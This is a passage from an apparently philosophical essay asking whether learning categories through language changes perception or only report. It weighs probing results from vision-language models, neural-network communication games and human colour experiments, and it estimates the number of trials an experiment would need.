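In two of the models that *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) examined, joint training with a language model made objects and their typical colours harder for a linear probe to read from the encoder, but they became readable again in later stages. The information must have been in the encoder's output in another format, unless the later stages reconstructed some of it from general knowledge.

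The language model may even do some of the visual processing. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) reports that the language model could largely make up for deliberately weakened processing of context in the visual representations. So although the border between encoder and language model is a convenient place to take measurements, it need not be the border between perception and report.

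### What the word "only" requires

The gaps in vision-language models show that a system's reports can be much poorer than its perception, as the weak thesis requires. But the weak thesis is about what happens when a learner *acquires* a category, and a gap in a trained model cannot show what training changed. A model with a poor readout might also have an encoder that its training categories thoroughly reshaped. CLIP's encoder, for instance, learned from captions.

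To show that communication changes only report, an experimenter has to measure perception before and after the lessons and show that it stayed the same. Finding no significant change isn't enough, since a small experiment could easily miss a real change. Suppose a learner can pick out the odd marten 84 per cent of the time, both before and after lessons in species. To estimate the change to within 2 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence, the experimenter would need about 2,600 trials before the lessons and as many after.

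In the communication games, learning a language changed the networks' representations whenever their vision could learn, so it is not generally true of networks that communication changes only report. It was true when vision was frozen, but only because the experimenters had prevented any other result. In people, the colour experiments and brain scans make it doubtful that words affect only description, though neither has shown conclusively that the effects are perceptual.

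These results do not support the strong thesis. The games changed which differences the networks emphasised among types they had already learned, and the squiggle results show that a model can register differences between things it has no names for. Learners almost certainly *can* acquire a category without any change in perception, since anyone can freeze a network's vision and train a new readout. A defender of the weak thesis could fall back on this claim, but it falls well short of the weak thesis.
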